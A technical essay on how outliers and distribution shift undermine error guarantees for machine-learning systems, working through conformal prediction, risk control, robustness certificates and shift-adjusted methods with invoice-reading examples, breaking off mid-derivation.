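# Outliers and Error Limits in Single and Connected AI Systems

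## Outliers, error limits and connected systems

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it makes mistakes at some rate. People who rely on such a system usually want a ceiling on that rate, such as no more than 15 misread documents in a thousand or one fatal accident in so many million hours of driving. An error limit is such a ceiling together with the conditions under which it holds. Most of these conditions concern the inputs, and the most important is that the inputs resemble the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs from which the system's training data came. An outlier is an input far outside that distribution. Engineers can try to detect outliers, repair them, refuse them or hand them to a person, and fairly simple arithmetic gives the effect of each measure on the error rate.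 The arithmetic gets harder when several AI systems use one another's outputs as inputs.

### Why the inputs decide whether a limit holds

An error rate depends on the inputs because it is measured on a sample of them. If a tester runs a model on 10,000 documents from the archive that supplied its training data and counts 100 wrong readings, the tester can conclude that the model misreads about 1% of documents from that archive. The tester cannot infer the error rate for documents from elsewhere, because the sample contained none.

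In the conference talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) pointed out that learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in actual use concentrate in a region that the training data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. It will not necessarily be large, since models often do tolerably well on unfamiliar inputs, but someone has to measure how well a particular model does because no theorem guarantees it in advance.

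Safety engineers write the condition down as an operational design domain, a description of the system and the surroundings (roads, weather, lighting) for which they make their safety claims. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that nobody may assume the guarantees hold outside the domain. Staying inside it isn't enough either, because a trained model covers its domain only approximately. For example, a model may never learn a rare traffic sign that belongs to the domain but appears in only a handful of training images. Dietterich observes that general-purpose AI has no defined domain except in narrow applications, so the condition that an error limit needs is hard even to state.

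The fullest recent account of what this means in practice is the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), in which a committee of American researchers and engineers covers cars, medical robots, power grids and other physical systems. It leaves out chatbots and describes the field as of the end of 2024. The committee found that machine-learning components fall short of safety standards because they "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events". It compares the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common requirement in safety-critical systems. The accuracy is 97.0% and the requirement is one error in a billion, so the error rate is about thirty million times too high. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet accuracy is measured per image and engineers often state such requirements per hour of operation;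 Dietterich, for example, gives one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. But the gap is too large for the difference in units to explain, and the committee seems right to conclude that the surrounding system has to provide the reliability that the component can't.

### Four things that go by the name of outlier

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly broadly as any input whose probability density under the distribution of normal inputs is at or below a small threshold. They also note a narrower usage in which, among pictures of cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred cat is a novelty. They drop this distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is reasonable for detection but much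 less so for deciding what to do next, as a model that reads business documents and passes on the results can illustrate.

If a model trained on invoices and delivery notes receives a court summons, the summons is a new kind of input, and none of the model's possible outputs is right. The sensible course is to withhold the answer, give the summons to a person and, if more arrive, collect examples and retrain. The National Academies treat handling new kinds of input as a permanent duty for any system in an open world, where new vehicles and diseases keep appearing even within the intended domain. A new kind of input can also look much like a familiar one. Ruff and colleagues point out that a white cat can be closer to a dog, pixel by pixel, than to other cats. Similarly, a pro-forma invoice, which doesn't demand payment, can differ from a real one by a single word.

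A corrupted input is different because it has a right answer, but something such as a coffee stain, a tilted photograph or a failing scanner has obscured it. Hodge and colleagues list similar problems in vehicles, including blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Refusing every corrupted input discards cases that a second scan or a unit conversion would fix. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, defines the task so that the classifier should still classify altered images of known classes, and the detector should flag only images of new classes.

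Real document readers score much lower on corrupted pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests them on matched versions of the same pages: clean, digitally degraded, and physically recaptured. One reader, dots.ocr, scores 63.82 points on clean pages, 56.78 on digitally degraded pages, and 38.04 on recaptured pages. Its score for mathematical formulas barely changes under digital degradation, from 46.44 to 45.84, but falls to 12.34 on recaptured pages. A test with only digital degradation would therefore have suggested that corruption barely affects formula recognition. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for treating each corruption as its own family because risks and remedies differ even within one type of shift.

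*DocPTBench* (2025) proposes that the damage occurs because many specialised readers begin by finding rectangular blocks of text, and text on a photographed page is often warped. MonkeyOCR, one of these readers, had an edit score of 14.6 on original English documents and 46.4 on photographed ones, where lower is better. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't separate the effect of warping from the effects of blur and bad lighting. Newer models do better. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports a drop of 7.84 points between clean and recaptured pages, compared with 15.04 for the previous version. All of these figures measure transcription quality, so they are not error rates in the sense of an error limit.

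Some outliers are rare extremes of a familiar kind, such as a legible, genuine invoice with 900 line items. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and which a driver should sometimes disregard, as when a traffic officer holds one upside down. Deleting such cases is a mistake, though Ruff and colleagues note that analysts often treat outliers as noise and remove them before doing anything else. It helps to collect more of these extremes deliberately, because statistical learning, as the National Academies explain, reaches a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones.

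People also speak of outliers when the whole stream of inputs has changed, which is usually called distribution shift. Each document may still look normal on its own. Suppose a company's branches stop scanning invoices and start photographing them with phones, so that photographs go from one document in fifty to one in three. Inspecting documents one at a time won't help much. Someone has to measure the error rate again on the new stream, and then probably retrain the model. The National Academies cite real cases from medicine, in which models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lost accuracy on images from another.

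Hodge and colleagues distinguish several forms of shift by which probability changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. In a label shift, the mix of answers changes (more credit notes, fewer invoices), while documents of each type look as before. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change, as when a tax office redefines which expenses count as travel. No check on the inputs alone can detect a concept shift. The terminology is not settled. "Semantic shift" means the arrival of new classes in *COOkeD*, whereas *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it by the relationship between input and answer.

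### Average and worst-case limits

Error limits come in two main forms, and outliers get past them by different routes.

An average guarantee limits the probability that a system errs on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, for instance to 1.5%. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, gives this kind of guarantee. The errors can still be concentrated in one group of inputs. If one small supplier sends 0.5% of all invoices, a model can misread every invoice from that supplier and still meet a 1.5% limit, provided it errs on no more than about 1% of the rest.

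A worst-case guarantee caps the error for every input in a specified set, however rare, but doesn't cover inputs outside the set. The usual set contains all images whose total pixel change from a given image is less than a stated amount. The National Academies judge the sets for which such proofs exist to be highly restrictive, and report that the methods do not scale to large networks. They add that simple changes to an image often can't describe a realistic shift such as a change in the weather. A coffee stain changes some pixels so much that the stained page also lies outside any set of nearly identical pages.

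An average guarantee fails when outliers are more frequent than the stated distribution allows, or when the model does worse on them. A worst-case guarantee no longer applies once a single input falls outside the set it covers. The National Academies suggest an intermediate target for future research: keeping risk (harm multiplied by probability) below a tolerance for every distribution in a given range. Whoever sets the range must then specify what share of outliers the system should withstand.

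### The arithmetic of one system

Divide the inputs into ordinary ones and outliers, and let p be the share of outliers. Then:

total error = (1 − p) × (error on ordinary inputs) + p × (error on outliers)

This is a weighted average, and it requires no assumption about how the model works. It also holds wherever one draws the line between ordinary inputs and outliers, as long as every term uses the same line.

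In an invented but fairly plausible example, the document reader errs on 1% of ordinary documents and 50% of outliers, 2% of documents are outliers, and the company and its customers have agreed on an error limit of 1.5%. Out of 10,000 documents, the 9,800 ordinary ones produce 98 errors and the 200 outliers produce 100, just over half of the total. The overall error rate is 1.98%, which exceeds the limit.

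An otherwise sound test that sampled only clean documents from the training archive would have shown 1%, well within the limit.

With the two error rates fixed, each additional percentage point of outliers adds 0.49 percentage points to the total error rate. The total stays within the limit only if outliers make up no more than about 1.02% of documents. If their share stays at 2%, the company could meet the limit by reducing the error rate on outliers from 50% to 26%, or by roughly halving the error rate on ordinary documents, to 0.51%. The second option stops working once outliers exceed 3% of documents, because errors on outliers alone then exceed the limit.

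The 50% error rate on outliers is the least reliable figure. A random sample of 500 documents contains about ten outliers, and with so few cases a true rate of 50% can easily be measured as 30% or 70%, which would put the total error rate at 1.58% or 2.38%. The company can get a larger sample by collecting outliers deliberately, but then it has to assume that they resemble the outliers still to come. The National Academies raise the same difficulty about tests of novelty detectors, and note that nobody can check the assumption before deployment. A cautious engineer who knew nothing about the model's performance on outliers would have to assume an error rate of 100%. The total would then be 2.98%, and to meet the limit, no more than about 0.5% of documents could be outliers.

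The formula counts errors and ignores their size. When the model misreads an amount, the size of the error may be what matters, and it has no natural maximum. If the model reads a single invoice for 1,200.00 as 120,000, that mistake adds almost 12 to the average error across all 10,000 invoices. A limit on the size of errors is therefore more sensitive to outliers than a limit on their frequency.

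### What connection adds

Suppose the reader's output goes to a second model, which approves payments. The second model receives a misread total as a cleanly typed number, without the stain or tilt that might have revealed the error. Whether such errors grow or shrink along a chain of systems depends on what each system does with them. If approved invoices later serve as training data for the reader, an error can also return to the system that made it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the 2010 Flash Crash as an example of such a loop. Automated trading systems overreacted to market aberrations, their reactions set off further reactions, and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. They forecast that more highly connected systems will bring more extreme events. Systems can also fail together without exchanging anything. A second reader that the company buys to check the first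 gives little protection if both misread the same stained pages. The formula for a single system does not account for connections or shared failures, so two companies could have readers and approval models with identical error rates, connect them differently, and make very different numbers of wrong payments.

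## How error limits are proved and where the proof stops applying

Any error limit for connected systems has to build on limits for the single systems in them. The proof behind split conformal prediction, the most common form of conformal prediction, is short enough to follow in full, and readers can see which step fails for an outlier.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The method works with any trained model without changing it. Suppose the document reader gives a probability to each of four document types (invoice, credit note, delivery note, reminder), and the company wants a set of types that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, so the permitted miss rate α is 10%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a recipe that works as follows in this case.

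1. Set aside a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. Here it contains 99 documents.
2. Give each of these documents a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right type, so a probability of 0.95 yields a score of 0.05.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases. This is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.82.
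4. For a new document, output every type whose score would be at or below the threshold, which means every type with a probability of at least 0.18. If the model gives 0.70 to invoice, 0.22 to credit note and less than 0.10 to each of the others, the set contains invoice and credit note.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The model was fixed beforehand and the same formula scores every document, so the scores are exchangeable too.

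Adding the new document's score, computed with its true type, to the 99 others gives 100 scores. The new score is still unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to hold any position in the sorted list (leaving ties aside). *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as the new case having no special status among the calibration cases. The set contains the true type exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. That happens when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has a probability of 90 in 100.

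Coverage, meaning how often the set contains the true answer, is therefore 90%. For other sample sizes, it lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), again assuming no ties. This result doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model gives valid sets that are too large to be useful, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that even using random noise as scores would produce valid sets.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new documents. If the cases are independent, the long-run coverage of any one threshold follows a beta distribution. With 99 calibration cases, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a company that calibrates once could easily end up with 87% or 93% coverage. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

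Strict targets also need a lot of data. The position in step 3 has to exist in the list, so n + 1 must be at least 1/α. A 10% miss rate needs 9 calibration cases and a 1.5% miss rate needs 66. With fewer cases, the only valid set is the one that contains every answer. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares AI with the failure rates in safety standards. The loosest level it lists for aviation is one failure in a thousand hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36 million images in that time. If every miss counted as a failure, calibrating to that level would take about 36 million labelled images.

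### The step that an outlier breaks

An outlier breaks the claim that all positions in the list are equally likely. If the calibration set contained no court summonses, a summons differs from the rest of the 100 cases, and its score probably belongs near the top. Smaller changes can also break the claim. *Robust Validation* (2020) points out that a change in the distribution of the inputs is enough to make the coverage guarantee fail.

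A summons is not one of the four types, so no set of them can contain the right answer. The set may also look normal, because if the model gives "reminder" a probability of 0.97, the output is that single type, as it would be for an easy document.

Suppose that 2% of new documents are outliers that the sets never cover, and that the calibration set contained none. Then:

coverage = 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 0% = 88.2%

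Among 10,000 documents there are now 1,180 misses instead of 1,000. Coverage of the ordinary documents is still 90%, so the extra misses are all among the 200 outliers. The company would have trouble noticing the 1.8-point drop in overall coverage, because it is smaller than the 3-point standard deviation from calibrating on only 99 cases.

Adding outliers to the calibration set restores average coverage but may not improve coverage of the outliers themselves. If they make up 2% of calibration cases too, exchangeability holds again and average coverage returns to 90%. But the outliers' high scores raise the threshold, so the method can reach 90% by covering 91.8% of ordinary documents and still no outliers.

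When almost every new case differs from the calibration set, coverage can fall far below its target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India. He calibrated them on 60 patients for 90% coverage, tested them on 61 others from the same hospital, and then applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

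| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.566 |
| Random forest | 0.967 | 0.206 | 0.761 |
| XGBoost | 0.967 | 0.227 | 0.740 |
| Support vector machine | 0.918 | 0.216 | 0.701 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.247 | 0.736 |

With only two possible answers, coverage of 0.2 is worse than a coin toss. Logistic regression gave exactly one answer for every Boston patient, and its coverage of 0.237 equals the share of those patients who had the disease (23 out of 97), as it would if the model had labelled everybody as ill. This fits Eniolade's explanation that the models, trained where 62.5% of patients had the disease, assigned probabilities that were much too high for Boston. Unlike logistic regression, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, returned an empty set for more than half the patients, and an empty set can at least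 serve as a warning.

The Boston data were a small demonstration cohort that its publisher released for workshops and software testing. Seven of the 24 measurements the models needed were missing altogether, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The study therefore illustrates a nearly complete break in exchangeability, and a hospital can't use it to estimate what drop to expect.

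Logistic regression also missed the target in Vellore, which Eniolade attributes to the model's poor probability estimates. That explanation is doubtful, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how good those estimates are. With 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, chance alone would produce a shortfall of this size in roughly one run in twenty.

### Conformal risk control and the need for a ceiling

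Coverage counts every miss equally, whether the reader takes a reminder for an invoice or the company pays a hundred times what it owes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other losses, provided that each loss has a finite ceiling B and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The most cautious setting must also keep the loss within the target. Let λ be the caution setting and α the permitted average loss. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

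(sum of the n calibration losses at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the new case's loss were known, one could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. Since its loss is unknown, the rule uses B, the largest value it could have. This can only make the choice of λ more cautious, which never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

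When the loss only records whether a miss occurred, it is 0 or 1, and B is 1. With 99 cases and a 10% target, the calibration set may contain at most nine misses, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks polyp pixels in images of the gut. The loss is the share of polyp pixels the model misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target average loss of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on the remaining 781 images was 9.87%. Random splitting makes the calibration and test images exchangeable, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the rule would perform at a new clinic.

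The ceiling matters because one large error can cost more than many ordinary ones combined. Let the loss be the number of euros paid wrongly, and let λ be the confidence level above which the company pays an invoice automatically. Suppose the reader makes 98 ordinary errors of 20 euros each in 10,000 documents, for a total of 1,960 euros. Reading one invoice for 1,200 euros as 120,000 costs 118,800 euros, about sixty times as much as the other 98 errors combined.

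If that is the largest possible error and the company wants an average loss of at most 5 euros, it needs at least 23,759 calibration invoices to make the term B/(n + 1) small enough, even if the reader misreads none of them. If there is no largest possible error, no λ satisfies the rule, so the company has to use the most cautious setting and pay nothing automatically.

The company can set a cap by blocking any payment above 5,000 euros that a person has not approved. Then 999 calibration invoices could be enough. The cap has to apply to the payments themselves. If the analyst merely records every larger loss as 5,000 euros, the proof limits only the recorded loss.

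Even with a ceiling on losses, the proof still requires exchangeability. Suppose again that 2% of new invoices are outliers of a kind absent from the calibration data, and that each costs the full 5,000 euros. The average loss could then rise from 5 euros to 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 104.90 euros. The ceiling still limits the loss on each invoice, but the average would be about twenty-one times the target.

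Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) limits the average loss in the worst part of the distribution instead of the overall average, which suits cases where a few errors cause most of the harm. It still requires exchangeable losses that never increase as the system becomes more cautious. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) proves limits for losses that have no maximum, provided their moments meet a condition, such as a bound on the average squared loss. This helps when we know how rare large errors are. But a single error of 118,800 euros in 10,000 invoices adds about 1.4 million to the average squared loss, so a sample without such an error provides very little evidence about whether the condition holds.

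### Why no method covers each input without assumptions

Ideally, coverage would be 90% on every input, including outliers, so that misses couldn't be concentrated in one group, as they could with the small supplier's invoices.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee an error limit at each individual input without assumptions about the distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for numerical predictions. A method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

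Suppose a model predicts the amount due from a scanned document, and consider two possible worlds that differ only in a tiny region around one particular scan. One document in a million falls in that region. In the first world those documents have ordinary totals, and in the second they all have totals of 7 million euros. A sample of 10,000 documents contains none from the region about 99% of the time, so the sample usually provides no evidence about which world is real.

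To achieve 90% coverage in the second world, the interval for that scan must include 7 million at least 90% of the time. It must also include 7 million at least 89% of the time in the first world, because the data differ so rarely between the two. The same reasoning applies to any other amount, so the interval must include practically every amount.

The result applies to finite samples and methods that must work for every distribution. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, coverage for each input can approach the target as the sample grows. But this relies on similar cases, and an outlier has few or none.

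Coverage is still hard to guarantee when it is required only in groups above a certain size. Barber and colleagues show that a method can keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs by reducing its overall miss rate to α × δ. They also prove that no method can do substantially better. For a miss rate of at most 10% in every group that makes up at least 2% of documents, the overall miss rate has to be 0.2%. That requires at least 499 calibration cases and usually much larger sets of answers, and the guarantee still assumes that the group is as common in calibration as in use.

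The company can do better if it names the groups in advance. It could calibrate separately on stained invoices. Nine of them would be enough for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, but the threshold would be so high that the sets might be very large. The company would also need to recognise stained invoices when they arrive. It cannot calibrate this way for a kind of document it has never seen.

*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) addresses groups that are too small to calibrate separately. It limits a weighted average of the groups' errors, with more weight on rare groups. This protects rare cases better than an ordinary average does, but the paper describes the method as highly conservative, and one group can still have high error if others have low error.

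Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, directly target inputs whose prediction sets are likely to miss the correct answer. On several image datasets, they found that when a classifier's top answer was wrong, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence rose. They therefore adjust the threshold using that confidence and a measure of whether the input is closer to training examples of the predicted class or of another class. This generally made coverage more even, but still could not guarantee it for each individual input.

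Outliers can lose coverage even when they come from the same data as everything else. In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) measured this on 12 datasets with numerical answers and a 90% coverage target. They compressed the inputs to two dimensions and defined outliers as the 5% of test cases most isolated from their neighbours. A standard conformal method covered between 79% and 91% of these outliers, depending on the dataset, while its overall coverage stayed at 90% or 91%. On a dataset about concrete, its intervals for outliers were on average 17% shorter than those for the most typical cases.

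CREDO, their own method, first fits a model that yields many plausible intervals for each input. It then trims the extremes, combines the intervals into one wide interval, and applies the conformal step. The plausible intervals tend to disagree where training data are sparse, so the final interval is wider there. CREDO covered 86% to 92% of outliers. In the dataset where the standard method did worst, coverage rose from 79% to 88%, but in an electricity dataset it fell from 91% to 88%.

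CREDO used a neural network and the standard method used decision trees, so part of the difference in results may come from the underlying model. The outliers were also fairly mild, since they were unusual members of a familiar population and similar cases could appear in the calibration set. A harder test would use a different kind of input altogether, such as a court summons sent to a system that reads invoices.

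### Worst-case certificates and the sets they cover

A worst-case guarantee covers the rare errors that an average can hide, but only within a specified set of inputs, usually all images within a small distance of a given image. A proof that the model's answer stays the same throughout the set is called a certificate.

Network verification obtains certificates by calculating how much each value inside a neural network can vary. For example, a unit might output 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. If both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier repeats this for each layer until it has a range for every final score. If the lowest possible score for "invoice" is above the highest possible score for any other type, the network classifies every image in the set as an invoice.

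The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation doesn't account for which values change together. If a later unit subtracts the value above from itself, the result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.6 to 0.6. Exact methods avoid this by treating "zero" and "positive" as separate cases for each unit. With 50 units that could be either, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, although good solvers can skip many of them.

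Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose this answer has a share of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is above one half. If someone changes the original image by a distance d, the share can fall at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That stays above one half as long as

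d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58. The distance d is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Since p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Sampling more copies doesn't extend the radius much. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95.

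Real damage to a document is far larger than the radius of 0.58. On a scan with a million pixels, a coffee stain that covers 1% of the page and darkens it by 0.3 has a distance of √(10,000 × 0.3²) = 30, about fifty times that radius. If moving the page sideways by one pixel switches 20,000 pixels at the edges of letters between black and white, the distance is 141, although a person would see no difference. Certifying against the stain with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 13, and noise that strong would hide the text completely.

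Researchers have also built certificates for changes such as rotation and brightness. These certificates reflect real conditions better, but someone has to write a formula for the possible changes in advance, which is hardly possible for unforeseen damage.

A certificate proves only that an answer will stay the same under small changes to the input, not that the answer is right. A certificate for the court summons might prove that the reader calls it a reminder and would still do so after any tiny change to the scan. On labelled test images, a tester can count the cases that are both correct and certified, but for a new input, there is no proof that the original answer is correct.

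A model may still work on inputs outside the certified set. In Lohn's experiments, accuracy declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training distribution, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. The decline can also be steep, as in the kidney study, where the models fell to near chance.

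## Error limits that allow for a change in the inputs

The conformal guarantee no longer holds when new inputs differ from the calibration set, as they do once the company's branches replace their scanners with phones. Statisticians have found several ways to keep some kind of error limit after such a change. All of them need extra information, such as how common photographs have become or the right answers for recent documents. They also have drawbacks, which differ considerably between methods.

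### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, dealt with covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Their weighted conformal prediction makes the old calibration set resemble the new inputs by counting some of its cases more heavily. A calibration case x gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x among new inputs) / (probability of x among old inputs)

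The switch to phones raises the share of photographs from one document in fifty to one in three. If nothing else about the documents changes, each photograph in the calibration set gets a weight of (1/3)/(1/50) = 16.7, and each scan gets (2/3)/(49/50) = 0.68. The threshold is now the score at or below which 90% of the total weight lies, rather than 90% of the cases. The new document also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite. With the right weights, coverage over the new mix is again at least 90%.

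That infinite score can make the sets useless. The calibration set of 99 documents would contain about two photographs and 97 scans, with a total weight of 99.3. A new photograph adds 16.7, which is 14% of the new total. This puts more than 10% of the weight on an infinite score, so the threshold is infinite and every photograph's set contains all four document types. With 1,000 calibration documents, 20 of them photographs, the new photograph has only 1.6% of the weight and the sets become informative.

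Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb for this size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 166 for these 1,000 documents. The coverage of a single threshold would then vary with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability.

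Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. They over-represented some conditions in the test cases. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighting raised this to 90.8%. They knew the true weights because they had created the shift. A company would have to estimate them, which it can do by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Estimating weights this way requires a large sample of new inputs, but not the right answers for them. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the wing test.

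But estimating the ratio would be far harder for a whole scanned page, which has about a million pixels, than for a wing measurement, which had only five input variables. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest looking for a simple variable that accounts for the whole change. In the example, that variable is whether someone scanned or photographed the page. For label shift, where the mix of answers changes, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points to a similar weighted method.

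A true outlier breaks the theorem's main condition, that any input possible in the new stream was also possible in the old one. If the old stream never contained a court summons, the summons has infinite weight. No calibration case resembles it, so there is no relevant score to count more heavily. Applied strictly, the formula gives the summons all four document types. None of them is right, but the size of the set is at least a warning.

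Software that limits p may remove even that warning. In the wing test, one of the classifiers gave p = 1 in about 2% of cases, so the researchers limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99. If the company did the same, with equal numbers of old and new documents, no weight could exceed 99. Against 1,000 calibration documents with an average weight of 1, the summons would have at most about 9% of the total weight. Because this is below 10%, the threshold would be finite, and the output could be the single type "reminder".

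### Subtracting a penalty for the distance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on the kind of change:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(R, Rⁱ)

The analyst chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and w̃ᵢ is that weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. R is the list of scores, including the new case's score, and Rⁱ is the same list after the new case and calibration case i swap places. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Under exchangeability, a swap doesn't change the distribution of the scores, so the penalty is zero.

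The penalty is easier to calculate when the cases are independent. If δ is the distance between the distribution of a calibration case and that of the new case, then d is at most 2δ − δ². In the earlier example, 2% of new documents are outliers of a kind absent from the 99 calibration documents, so δ is 0.02. With equal weights, the penalty is at most 0.99 × 0.0396, or 3.9 percentage points, so coverage is at least 86.1%. This bound is a little loose, since the direct calculation gave 88.2%. When all the calibration cases come from one distribution, a simpler argument, which Barber and colleagues also mention, limits the loss to δ, so coverage is at least 88%.

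For the switch to phones, δ is 1/3 − 1/50 = 0.31, and even the simpler argument guarantees coverage of only about 59%. For a summons considered on its own, δ is 1, and the formula gives a lower bound of −9%, which guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method, including theirs, can guarantee coverage for a case from a distribution unlike that of the training data.

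The bound is more useful for gradual change, if the company keeps adding recent labelled documents to the calibration set. If the weights shrink by a factor ρ with each document back in time, and the distribution moves by at most ε per document, the penalty is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, the penalty is at most 2 percentage points, and a long calibration history is equivalent to about 199 equally weighted documents. With ρ = 0.999, it would be equivalent to about 2,000, but the penalty could reach 20 points.

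If a sudden change happened k labelled documents ago, the penalty is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this limit is about 37 percentage points after 100 documents and 5 after 300.

Nobody can measure ε or δ from a stream of scanned pages. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of how the inputs change is enough to choose sensible weights, which seems fair. But a rough idea doesn't give the company a figure for the penalty, so it can't state an error limit to its customers.

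In a test on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% and the weighted version covered 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When the prediction model was also trained with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. After shuffling the records, which makes them exchangeable, every version came within a percentage point of 90%.

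A test on the 2020 American presidential election was harder. It used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere, and gave more weight to counties with similar populations. The weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, or to 84.0% when the prediction model was weighted too, but both figures are still well short of the target.

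Their paper also shows that outliers do much less damage in the calibration set than among the new cases. If a share ε of independent calibration cases is corrupted and the new case is clean, a miss rate of α rises to at most α/(1 − ε). With 2% corrupted, a 10% miss rate becomes at most 10.2%, however bad the corruption. This limit does not apply if the new case is an outlier.

### Adjusting the threshold after each miss

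Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't estimate the change at all. Their method watches for misses and corrects the threshold as it goes. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ, uses it in place of the target α to set the threshold for case t, and then updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and a starting working rate of 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate to 0.091, so the threshold rises and the next set tends to be larger. A hit raises the working rate by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which moves the miss rate towards one in ten.

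The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates. After T cases, the working rate has moved by γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, Tα, and the actual number. It can't move far, because below zero the method outputs every possible answer and can't miss, and above one it outputs nothing and is sure to miss. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

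|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

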